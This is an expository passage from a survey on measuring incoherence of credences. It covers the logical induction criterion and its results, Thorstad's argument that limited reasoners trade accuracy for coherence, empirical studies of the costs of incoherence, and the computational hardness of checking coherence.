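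Konek quotes one passage of *Unsettled Thoughts* in which Staffel calls moving directly towards the closest coherent credences "a reasonable way to improve coherence" when the reasoner has no information suggesting that one credence deserves more revision than another. But even this modest suggestion is hard to follow, because the reasoner has to find the closest coherent credences before she can move towards them, and if she could find them, she would have no obvious reason to stop before reaching them.

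## Logical induction and its limit on what efficient bettors can win

Rates of sure loss are calculated for a bettor who can use any mathematical fact, however hard to discover, so someone with credence 0.1 in each possible value of an unknown digit of π counts as badly incoherent. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that Dutch book arguments are too demanding, since a bettor can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Hacking had already proposed weakening the coherence condition.

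*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book standard by limiting the bettor's computing power. The reasoner sets prices on mathematical sentences each day, and she only has to be safe from betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly. These strategies may win some money from her, but none may win without limit while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of prices that meets this condition is called a logical inductor.

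The researchers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wanted a theory of uncertainty about facts that follow from what the reasoner already knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty because it requires logical omniscience. Hacking and others had suggested that a reasoner need not respect an implication until she has proved it, but that doesn't determine what credence she should have in the meantime.

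### Prices, proofs and bettors

On each day $n$, the reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, at which she will buy or sell $1 tickets on that sentence. The prices must be fractions that a computer can calculate.

A separate process, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, publishes theorems. They require only that a computer can run it, that it has published finitely many sentences by any given day, and that it never withdraws one. In their standard example, by day $n$ it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

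The set of possible worlds on day $n$, $W_n$, now contains every assignment of true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by day $n$ true. A world in which the remote digit of π is 3 therefore stays possible until the published theorems rule it out. $W_n$ shrinks as the process publishes more theorems.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the bettor a trader. A bettor is efficient if a computer program can produce their strategy for each day $n$ in at most $p(n)$ steps, where $p$ is a fixed polynomial such as $n^2$ or $10n^3$. The program is therefore allowed more steps each day.

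The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including the current day's, into a number of tickets to buy or sell. It must be continuous, so that a small change in prices produces only a small change in the order. For example, a bettor could set the number of tickets to 0.7 minus the price in dollars, buying when a ticket costs less than 70 cents and selling when it costs more.

Garrabrant and colleagues need continuity because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A bettor who buys a ticket below 50 cents and sells one otherwise would make money at every price the reasoner could choose. If the bettor's strategy is continuous, there is a price between buying and selling at which they do neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences,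 one for each day, converge to 50 cents.

Let $\beta_i(X)$ be the number of tickets on sentence $X$ that the bettor buys on day $i$ (negative if they sell), and $P_i(X)$ the price. In a world $w$, the bettor's holdings after day $n$ are worth

$$V_n(w) = \sum_{i \le n}\sum_X \beta_i(X)\,\big(w(X) - P_i(X)\big)$$

The bettor exploits the prices if the set of values $V_n(w)$, over all days $n$ and all worlds $w$ in $W_n$, is bounded below but not above. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient bettor exploits them.

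Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a bettor buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, then by day 9 the bettor has spent $4.50 on tickets that are worthless in some possible world. On day 10, the ten tickets are worth $10 in every remaining world, a profit of $5, and each later day adds another 50 cents. The net value of the bettor's holdings never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so the bettor exploits the prices.

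A bettor can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but neither X nor Y, and the bettor buys ten tickets on X at 20 cents each and ten on Y at 30 cents each. Once "X or Y" is proved, these tickets, which cost $5 in total, are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with the proofs so far.

The criterion also differs from the Dutch book condition in that exploiting the prices doesn't require a certain profit. A bettor exploits them if the bettor's possible winnings have no limit but the possible losses do. Suppose the axioms leave a sentence open, and its price sinks towards zero. A bettor with $1 can spend 50 cents when the price is below a half, 25 cents when it is below a quarter, and so on, buying at least one ticket each time. The bettor never risks more than the dollar, but in a world where the sentence is true, the total value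 of the tickets grows without limit.

A logical inductor's price for an open sentence therefore can't converge to 0 or, by the same reasoning, to 1. In this respect the criterion is stricter than coherence, because a coherent reasoner can be certain of an open sentence without being vulnerable to a Dutch book.

### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction first finds prices that protect the reasoner against one bettor and then combines all the efficient bettors into one.

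Given a single bettor's strategy for the day, we can raise the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the bettor would buy, or lower it by the number they would sell, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it leaves some list of prices unchanged.

At such a fixed point, the bettor can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, since any other trade would move the price. Neither trade can make a profit in any world. For the bettor who buys 0.7 minus the price in tickets, the fixed point is 70 cents, where they don't trade. For a bettor who always buys one ticket, the fixed point is $1.

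A computer can't always find the fixed point exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the bettor gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days.

To combine the bettors, we first list all the efficient strategies by pairing every computer program with every polynomial and stopping each program when it reaches the time limit its polynomial sets. For each strategy and each whole number $b$, we then make a version that scales down its bets so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars. The combined bettor gives the $b$-dollar version of strategy $k$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and includes strategy $k$ from day $k$ onwards.

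The weights keep the combined bettor's possible losses small:

$$\sum_k \sum_b 2^{-k-b}\, b \;=\; \sum_k 2^{-k}\, \sum_b b\,2^{-b} \;=\; 1 \times 2 \;=\; 2$$

If some efficient bettor could exploit the prices, one of the budgeted versions of their strategy would also win without limit. However small the weight on that version, its weighted winnings would eventually exceed the $2 that all the others can lose, and the combined bettor would win without limit too. But the prices keep the combined bettor's winnings below $1, so no efficient bettor exploits them.

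The same numbers cap what each strategy can win from these particular prices. The $b$-dollar version of strategy $k$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$, and its weighted winnings can't exceed the $1 the combined bettor may gain plus the $2 the others may lose, so it always wins less than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. The cap doubles with each place in the list, and an interesting strategy is likely to be far down because the list contains every program paired with every polynomial.

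This protection requires an enormous amount of computing. The reasoner tries one list of prices after another, and for each list she checks every combination of truth values for the sentences in play. Fifty sentences have $2^{50}$ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm wastes resources and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that a stricter definition of efficiency, such as a limit of about $n^2$ steps, would make the reasoner faster but less intelligent.

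The criterion limits the bettors' computing but not the reasoner's. In this construction, she does far more computing than any one of the bettors she is protected from. Savage asked for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. This one doesn't, because it doesn't address which questions are worth her time.

### Coherence in the limit

Each sentence's price converges. Suppose one instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A bettor could buy a ticket each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it each time the price rose above 60, gaining more than 20 cents per cycle with less than 40 cents at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues' full proof replaces this abrupt strategy with a continuous one.

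The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence, and the remaining credence spread coherently over the sentences that the axioms leave open. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a bettor could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents every day, without risk, by buying a ticket. If the prices of two incompatible sentences X and Y didn't add up to the price of "X or Y" in the limit, a bettor could also profit without risk by trading tickets on X and Y against tickets on "X or Y".

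A computable reasoner about arithmetic can at best be coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) studies coherent credences over all the sentences of arithmetic. In Gaifman and Snir's influential 1982 framework, coherent credences give 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. No formula of arithmetic can define such credences, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. The paper also considers a weaker framework based on what the axioms prove, in which some coherent credences are definable but none are computable.

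Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself, and an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski already met it. Suppose a slow program takes a number and returns a number, and a reasoner prices both "the output for 7 is 0" and "the output for 7 is 1" at $1 until the program finishes. If she corrects these prices when the answer arrives, they don't affect the limit, but she ought to notice much earlier that the two sentences can't both be true.

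The main results of *Logical Induction* concern this intermediate period. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one for each day, then a logical inductor's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each input, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still provable by running the program, though for the $n$th input this might take vastly longer than $n$ days. The logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, because otherwise a bettor could win without limit by buying these tickets whenever they were cheap.

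Listing one sentence a day rather than several makes little difference. An efficient program that lists one theorem a day can also list two a day, or $n^2$ by day $n$, and the result applies to those lists too.

The prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth values the reasoner doesn't know. For the same program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to almost 1 on day $n$ for large $n$. More generally, suppose the truth values in each group of sentences satisfy some linear equation or inequality, and an efficient program can list these constraints, with bounded coefficients. On day $n$, the prices of the $n$th group then satisfy the $n$th constraint up to an error that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For example, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices add up to about 3 for large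 $n$, even if nobody can tell yet which three.

### A sentence and its negation

The simplest case has a short proof. Let an efficient program list a sentence $X_n$ for each day, and let $s_n$ be the amount by which the prices of the sentence and its negation on that day add up to more than 1:

$$s_n = P_n(X_n) + P_n(\text{not-}X_n) - 1$$

The bettor sells $s_n$ tickets on each of the two sentences, which means buying if $s_n$ is negative. This strategy is efficient because the program lists the sentences quickly and the number of tickets is a continuous function of the prices.

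For the tickets, the bettor receives $s_n(1 + s_n)$ dollars. Every world respects "not", so exactly one of the two sentences is true in each, and the bettor has to pay out $s_n$ dollars. The profit is

$$s_n(1+s_n) - s_n = s_n^2$$

in every world. After $n$ days, the holdings are worth $s_1^2 + \dots + s_n^2$, which is never negative. If this sum grew without limit, the bettor would exploit the prices. In a logical inductor the sum therefore stays finite, which is only possible if $s_n$ converges to 0. This means that the prices of the sentence and its negation come to sum to 1.

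The bettor can do better by selling a full ticket on each sentence when $s_n$ is at least $2^{-n}$ and proportionally less when it is positive but smaller, and by buying in the same way when $s_n$ is negative. Compared with always trading full tickets, this costs at most $2^{-n}/4$ dollars on day $n$, and so at most 25 cents in total. So the sum of all the gaps $|s_n|$ is finite too.

For a sentence and its negation, $|s_n|$ is both the sum of the differences from the nearest coherent credences and the sure loss on bets of up to $1 per sentence. Because the $|s_n|$ have a finite sum, a logical inductor can lose only a finite total amount on all the pairs an efficient program lists. Gaps of $1/n$ would be too large, even though they shrink to zero, because their sum grows without limit.

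The argument is more complicated for three exclusive sentences, such as the program's possible outputs, because the bettor may have to wait a long time for theorems showing that exactly one of them is true. Until then, all three tickets pay out in some possible worlds, so a bettor who sold tickets every day could accumulate ever larger possible losses. Garrabrant and colleagues' bettor waits for each trade to become safe before making the next. This is enough to prove that the sum of the prices converges to 1, but not that the gaps have a finite total.

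### Fifty days of losses

Suppose that every day a reasoner gives credence 0.6 to a new sentence and 0.6 to its negation. A bettor who sells her a ticket on each, paying $1 if true, gains 20 cents a day, or $10 after 50 days. If this continues forever, her prices fail the logical induction criterion. If she stops after 50 days, they may well pass it, because finite winnings don't count as exploitation.

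Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. For example, we could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day.

The reason is easiest to see if only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on the changed days. Suppose a bettor could exploit the changed prices. Another bettor could store those prices and make the same trades against the original ones. The two bettors' holdings would differ only by the trades on the changed days, which are worth a limited amount. The second bettor would therefore exploit the original prices, which is impossible if those prices come from a logical inductor.

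The table compares the criterion with the rate of incoherence for several patterns of credences. Each rate covers a single day's sentences and equals the sure loss divided by the sum of the stakes. In the second and third rows, the reasoner switches to the prices of a logical inductor when the period ends.

| Credences each day | Rate of incoherence | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in a new sentence and its negation, for ever | 0.1 | fails |
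| 0.6 in both for 50 days | 0.1 during the 50 days | passes |
| 0.99 in both for a million days | 0.49 during the million days | passes |
| $0.5 + 1/(2n)$ in both on day $n$, for ever | $1/(2n)$, shrinking to 0 | fails |
| 0.1 in each value of a new, unpredictable digit of π | 0.9 | can pass |

A reasoner either meets the criterion or fails it, so the criterion can't rank the reasoners in the first column who fail. A reasoner with credence 0.51 in both sentences every day fails just as one with 0.99 does. The criterion also doesn't account for the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence divides a sure loss by the stakes, but under the criterion the bettor can risk a dollar or a billion dollars, as long as the amount is fixed in advance for all time.

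The last row differs from the others because the two standards allow different bettors. The rate allows a bettor who knows the digit, but the criterion allows none if the digits are so remote that no efficient strategy can predict them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such digits, a logical inductor's price for each sentence "the digit is 7" on the day it is listed converges to 0.1. (They define this unpredictability as the condition that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out cases in which the sentence is true more often or less often than a tenth of the time.) The person who sensibly declined to compute the digit therefore does well by the criterion.

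Each price converges to a coherent limit, but the reasoner's daily degree of incoherence need not shrink over time. If we measure incoherence by the largest difference from coherent credences, and require coherent credences to be certain of every arithmetical theorem, it stays at about 0.9 or above. This is because, although the old digits are eventually settled, a new one comes up each day. The problem does not arise in the convergence result of Seidenfeld and colleagues, because there the reasoner learns about one fixed quantity.

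The reasoner in the construction does even worse by this measure. On any day, she prices all but finitely many sentences at 0, including the logical truth "X or not-X" for every X she hasn't considered yet. A bettor can get a ticket on one of these for nothing and collect $1 in every world, so her rate of incoherence is always 1, the highest possible. A fairer measure would count only the sentences she has considered and only the worlds consistent with the published theorems. Even then, the results described so far cover sentences that some efficient program can list, and don't show that all her prices together come close to coherence by any particular day.

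None of these results specifies when prices become accurate. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that prices come right "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ stays within that margin of the correct value. That day can be arbitrarily late, and they describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor.

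The cap on winnings in the logical induction construction shows how poor the guarantee is. Consider a strategy that sells tickets on a sentence and its negation only when their prices add up to more than 1. It never shows a loss, so its \$1 version is identical to the strategy itself, and if it is the $k$th strategy in the list, its winnings must stay below $3 \times 2^{k+1}$ dollars. For the 20th strategy, the cap is about \$6.3 million. The reasoner could lose 20 cents a day for 86,000 years before reaching it. Her real losses might be much smaller, but this argument doesn't show that they are.

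Before the prices settle, a conditional credence can exceed 1. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" applies to two sentences, X and Y, might on day 17 price Y at 0.01 and "X and Y" at 0.12. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional credence of 1,200% in X given Y. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional credences at 1 and prove that the conditional prices still form a logical inductor, with Y added to the axioms.

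We need the degree measures to tell how incoherent a reasoner is now, or whether a correction has helped her. The logical induction criterion is better suited to judging a method of reasoning over its whole future. It also makes some distinctions that the rates don't. A sequence of credences can fail the criterion even if its rate shrinks to zero, as in the fourth row, and a reasoner who avoids every Dutch book can fail it by being certain of something the axioms leave open.

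### What the criterion implies about accuracy

The definition of a logical inductor has consequences for accuracy, though it doesn't mention accuracy. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ converges to 1, so its Brier penalty converges to 0. For unpredictable digits of π, the price of each possible value converges to 0.1, so the penalty for the ten sentences about one digit stays at about 0.90, the same as for the person who declined to compute the digit.

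Garrabrant and colleagues also prove results about calibration. A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the sentences to which she gives credence 0.8 are true. If a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence is near 0.8 on infinitely many days, and the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, then the limit is about 0.8. As they point out, a reasoner can improve her calibration without becoming more accurate. If too many of the sentences to which she gave credence 0.8 turned out false, she can make up for them by giving credence 0.8 to some sentences she is sure are true.

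They therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient method can pick out a group of sentences whose prices are consistently too high or too low, provided the proportion of true sentences in the group converges.

We can connect the criterion to accuracy more directly by turning a rival's credences into bets. Let $p$ be the reasoner's price for a sentence, $q$ the credence of a rival, and $w$ the truth value. A bettor who trusts the rival buys $q - p$ tickets, and gains

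$$(q-p)(w-p) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(w-p)^2 - (w-q)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}(q-p)^2$$

The expression in square brackets is the rival's lead in accuracy over the reasoner, measured by Brier score. The last term is never negative, so the bettor always wins at least half of that lead.

Suppose an efficient program can calculate the rival's credences, perhaps using a continuous formula that includes the reasoner's prices. The bettor would exploit the prices if the rival's lead could grow without limit and the rival could never fall more than a fixed amount behind in any world still possible at the time. A logical inductor therefore has no such rival.

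This is a limited version of the accuracy argument for coherence. For example, suppose the reasoner has credence 0.6 in both a new sentence and its negation each day. A rival with credence 0.5 in both is more accurate by 0.02 every day in every world. The matching bettor sells a tenth of a ticket on each sentence and gains 2 cents a day, half of it from half the rival's lead and half from the last term. If an efficient rival accuracy-dominates a logical inductor's prices on each day's sentences, the rival's daily leads in accuracy must have a finite sum. The reasoner can satisfy the criterion and remain dominated when only a long computation could find the dominating credences, as with the digit of π.

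The condition that the rival can never fall far behind is strong. A rival might be more accurate on average and still not meet it, if the theorems that settle each day's sentence take longer and longer to appear. In some possible world, all the unsettled bets then go against the bettor, and the possible losses are unbounded. The bettor can avoid this by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, but then has to skip most of the sentences, and the rival may have no advantage on those the bettor does bet on.

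Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate why the delay matters with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a block are true if some very remote digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should have credence 0.5 in every sentence. If the third block is true and the fourth is false, at least 90% of the first 111 sentences are true, but at least 90% of the first 1,111 are false. Her credences will look badly calibrated for long periods, even though she has made no mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor avoids this problem on groups of sentences where an efficient program can find out how the earlier ones turned out before the inductor has to assign a credence to the next.

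No preprint up to October 2026 seems to connect logical induction with degrees of incoherence or with accuracy domination. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the question of how a program should assign something like probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Seidenfeld and colleagues start from the same problem as Garrabrant and colleagues, but don't include logical induction among the answers to Savage that they reviewed in 2019. Garrabrant and colleagues come closest to making the connection when they say that the work most similar to theirs may be the research by Thimm, Potyka and others on inconsistent knowledge bases.

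## Whether limited reasoners must trade accuracy for coherence

The accuracy results compare credence functions but leave out how a reasoner arrives at them. In practice, she can choose only her methods of forming credences, and a method that makes her credences more accurate may also make them less coherent. David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and mental resources often have to choose between more accurate methods and more coherent ones.

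Thorstad models his claim on the familiar idea that the most accurate ways of judging something tend to take the most effort, so a sensible person balances accuracy against effort. He compares methods by how accurate and how coherent we can expect their judgments to be, and claims that accuracy and coherence often but not always conflict.

### A better rule that goes in circles

His main example starts from "take the best", a rule of thumb for judging which of two cities is larger. A person lists some cues to a city's size, such as having an airport or being a national capital, and ranks them by how often they give the right answer when they distinguish two cities. She then goes down the list to the first cue on which the cities differ and judges the city that does better on it to be larger.

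The rule is quick and often accurate, but a city that wins on the top cue counts as larger however badly it does on all the others. Thorstad's remedy is to keep a running score. Each cue gives a point to the city that does better on it, and the person stops when one city is ahead by some fixed number of points. Take the best is the version that stops at a lead of one. Suppose she waits for a lead of two, and three cities have these values:

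| Cue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- A against B: they tie on the first cue, B wins the second, and A wins the next three. A leads by two after the fifth cue.
- B against C: C wins the first cue and B wins the next three. B leads by two after the fourth cue.
- C against A: C wins the first two cues, and she stops there.

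Her three judgments go in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The take-the-best heuristic never produces a circle. With these cues, it ranks C first, B second and A third.

The circle arises because the three comparisons use different amounts of information. Over all five cues A beats C by three to two, but she stops after the second cue. If she always read all five cues, she would rank the cities A, B, C, but she would have to read 15 rows of the table instead of 11. Reading everything is often too demanding, as Thorstad points out, and it doesn't always prevent a circle. If one cue ranks the cities A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two cues to one.

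Thorstad argues that the two-point rule is more accurate than take the best, but he doesn't test this. He reasons that the rule approaches a simple count of all the cues as the required lead grows, and that such counts are thought to do about as well as linear regression in many settings. But *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) cites a study of 51 environments in which rules like take the best were bound to agree with a weighted sum of the cues in 90% to 97% of comparisons. Reading more cues can add little accuracy in such environments. The paper adds that the simpler rule is likely to predict better when people have to estimate the weights from small samples.

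A circle of judgments involves incoherent credences only if the reasoner is confident enough in the judgments. If no two cities are the same size, either one or two of the three statements in the circle are true, so credences in them are coherent if they add up to between 1 and 2. A credence of 0.6 in each is therefore coherent, but equal credences above 2/3 are not. Suppose the reasoner knows that the two-point rule is right 80% of the time, and so has credence 0.8 in each statement. A bettor can then sell her a ticket on each statement that pays $1 if the statement is true, for a total of $2.40. At most two of the tickets will pay out, so she loses at least 40 cents.

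### More methods and more information

Thorstad identifies two general causes of the conflict between accuracy and coherence. The first is the variety of rules of thumb that a person uses. No rule works well everywhere, so up to a point she judges more accurately if she has more rules to choose from. But each new rule increases the risk that she will apply different rules to the same question at different times and get different answers.

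In his example, you buy cereal every week for your Aunt Edna and have to judge which of two brands she would prefer. You could apply a quick rule on every trip, or you could think hard on the first trip and then rely on memory until something makes you reconsider, such as enough weeks having passed. Suppose you start with the muesli, and the manufacturer gradually shrinks the boxes and raises the price. The quick rule is based only on quality, so it keeps favouring the muesli. With the second method, your judgement switches from the muesli to the granola from one week to the next, though neither Edna nor the cereals have changed in between. The second method is less consistent, but it eventually gets the right answer.

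Thorstad considers the objection that you have simply changed your mind. He replies that you gained no relevant evidence between the last two trips and that Edna's tastes stayed the same. This is a good reply if coherence includes consistency over time. But the measures of incoherence described so far apply to credences held at one time. If, on the last trip, you also conclude that Edna would have preferred the granola a week earlier, your opinions that day may be fully coherent.

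The other cause is complexity. A person who can use a lot of information has to decide how much of it to use each time, so she may treat the same object differently on different occasions. Suppose you ignore price differences below $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star, and care more about price than safety. Car A costs $19,000 and has 4 stars, car B costs $18,600 and has 2.5, and car C costs $17,800 and has 1. You prefer A to B and B to C for their safety, but C to A for its price. Always buying the cheapest car would avoid this circular preference but lead to worse purchases.

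Thorstad also cites the observation that nonhuman animals are often more coherent than people. Researchers have found framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes the decision, in chimpanzees, bonobos and starlings, but nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants. The plant case is weak evidence for the tradeoff, because a plant has few if any judgments that could conflict.

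### How much incoherence costs

Psychologists often assume that incoherence is costly. Arkes and colleagues searched for studies that had measured the cost, and found very few.

They first looked for people who had become money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay to trade C for B, B for A and A for C, ending up where she started with less money. In 107 articles, they found no one who had been repeatedly exploited in this way.

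They then looked at preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the lottery she rejected. Only four of the 1,036 articles they found tested whether people lost money as a result. In these studies, a trader exploited the participants' reversals, and the participants learned quickly:

- In one study, the share of reversals was 33% at the start, had halved after three rounds, and was below 5% after the ninth.
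- In another, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit on trading.
- In a third, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.
- In the fourth, reversals were as frequent as before but cost 39% less on average.

Arkes and colleagues reviewed two hundred publications on whether adding an option changes people's choice between the others, and found no evidence that such changes left people worse off. They also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers on judgment and decision making. Those who replied proposed ten studies, of which only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that gave "A and B" better odds than A alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs in 1983.

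Most of this evidence concerns preferences. The most relevant study of credences that Arkes and colleagues cite surveyed 125 academics, almost all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. It tested whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' theorem and how well they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. With a sample of 125, however, the true correlation could still be almost 0.2 in either direction.

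Their clearest example of the difference between coherence and accuracy concerns the cause of AIDS. Someone with credence 0.01 that HIV causes AIDS and 0.99 that it doesn't is coherent, but has a Brier score of about 1.96. Someone with credence 0.999 that it does and 0.01 that it doesn't is slightly incoherent, since her credences add up to 1.009, but has a Brier score of about 0.0001. In South Africa, Thabo Mbeki's government held a belief like the first, and by one estimate its failure to provide treatment in time led to about 330,000 deaths.

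Defenders of coherence can accept this. The accuracy theorem guarantees that the second person could do slightly better with coherent credences, but it doesn't imply that she does worse than the first person.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm isn't evidence that it's harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may not have published studies that found none. The four studies with a trader also suggest a different conclusion from theirs, since participants lost money when someone exploited their incoherence, and became more coherent when this happened. The searches do show that such traders are rare outside the laboratory. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the Dutch book argument predicts financial losses, but not for those who, like Skyrms, use the bets only to illustrate a fault in the reasoner's opinions.

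### The cost of checking

Arkes and colleagues also argue that being coherent would take people too much time. Suppose someone knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. She has 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. Arkes and colleagues estimate that checking each pair for one second would take over six years of eight-hour days, but it would take about 156 such days. They also say the number of pairs grows exponentially, but it grows only with the square of the number of beliefs.

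Checking credences in pairs is manageable, but it can miss incoherence. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.4 in each of three statements, exactly one of which must be true. Every pair is coherent, but the three credences sum to 1.2 instead of 1. In larger sets, finding an incoherence can require considering any number of statements together.

The computer scientists Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that checking coherence is NP-complete in general. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

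Checking coherence is in NP because any coherent set of credences has a short proof that it is coherent. If fifty credences are coherent, they are a weighted average of the truth values in at most 51 worlds, even if there are 2^50 possible worlds. A computer can quickly verify the average given those worlds and their weights, but finding them is hard.

No known method for checking coherence is always fast. Suppose a reasoner is certain of each statement in a long list. Her credences are coherent if and only if some world makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Uncertainty can make the task harder. If each statement consists of at most two simple parts joined by "or", a computer can quickly check whether all the statements can be true together, but Georgakopoulos and his coauthors proved that checking credences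 in such statements is NP-complete.

A rough estimate of the degree of incoherence is not always easier to get than an exact answer. Suppose again that the reasoner is certain of $m$ statements. If some world makes them all true, her distance from coherence is zero. Otherwise every world makes at least one of them false, so any coherent credences in them add up to at most $m - 1$. Her credences add up to $m$, so the total difference between them and the nearest coherent credences is at least 1. A method that always estimated this total to within 0.4 could tell 0 from 1 or more, and would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

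A Bayesian network represents a probability distribution as a diagram of dependencies. Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation with these networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate calculation is too. Both results concern the difficulty of working out the probabilities a network implies. Arkes and colleagues cite them as results about checking consistency, but a Bayesian network defines a single probability distribution, so it can't be incoherent.

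These results concern the worst case. Checking coherence requires only addition for a statement and its negation, or for any list of alternatives of which exactly one is true.

They also don't show that becoming less incoherent is hard. Suppose a reasoner has the credences in the first row of this table and corrects one mistake at a time, moving to the nearest credences (by squared distance) that obey the rule she has broken.

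| | A | not-A | A and B | Squared distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.0243 |
| After correcting A and not-A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |
| After correcting A and "A and B" | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.0011 |

The first correction creates a new mistake, since she now has more credence in "A and B" than in A. But it cuts her total incoherence by more than four fifths. The second correction makes her credences in A and not-A add up to 1.04, but it reduces her total incoherence again.

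This happens because every coherent credence function obeys the rule she is applying. The inequality behind the accuracy theorem also holds for the larger set of credences that obey that rule, so moving to the nearest of them brings her closer to every coherent credence function and to every possible world. She therefore becomes more accurate under the Brier score whatever the truth is. Her first correction improves her total score by 0.02 in every world.

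She can therefore reduce her incoherence without solving the hard problem, though she may not know how much remains. The method works only for logical relations she has noticed, so it doesn't help someone who hasn't computed a remote digit of π.

### Judging credences and spending effort

Thorstad's tradeoff seems to conflict with the result that a reasoner becomes more accurate in every world by moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. Thorstad explains that the result compares sets of credences, while his claim concerns the thinking that produces them. He takes this distinction from Herbert Simon, who argued that a theory of limited reasoners has to study their procedures as well as the outcomes. To become more coherent, a person has to change how she thinks, and beyond some point the change makes her less accurate.

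Joyce and Staffel can accept this, because they use coherence to judge credences and don't tell people how to spend their effort. On their view, circular judgments about the three cities are a flaw in a person's opinions, even if she was right to use the rule that produced them.

Thorstad describes three positions that a defender of coherence might take, and raises a difficulty for each:

- Coherence is a standard for how attitudes fit together, and doesn't determine what people ought to do. Defenders must then admit that people who don't pursue coherence may be beyond criticism or even deserve praise.
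- People ought to pursue coherence at any cost. Defenders must then explain why anyone should prefer it to accurate judgments and good decisions.
- Coherence is one aim among several. Defenders must then say how to weigh it against accuracy, when many philosophers would always put accuracy first.

Joyce and Staffel hold the first position and already believe what Thorstad asks them to admit. His argument therefore doesn't affect the use of degrees of incoherence to judge credences, but it counts against the view that limited reasoners should be as coherent as they can. Zynda comes close to this view when he says that better equipment obliges the machinist to make rounder parts. A person with an extra hour to think may gain more accuracy by looking up facts than by making her credences more coherent.

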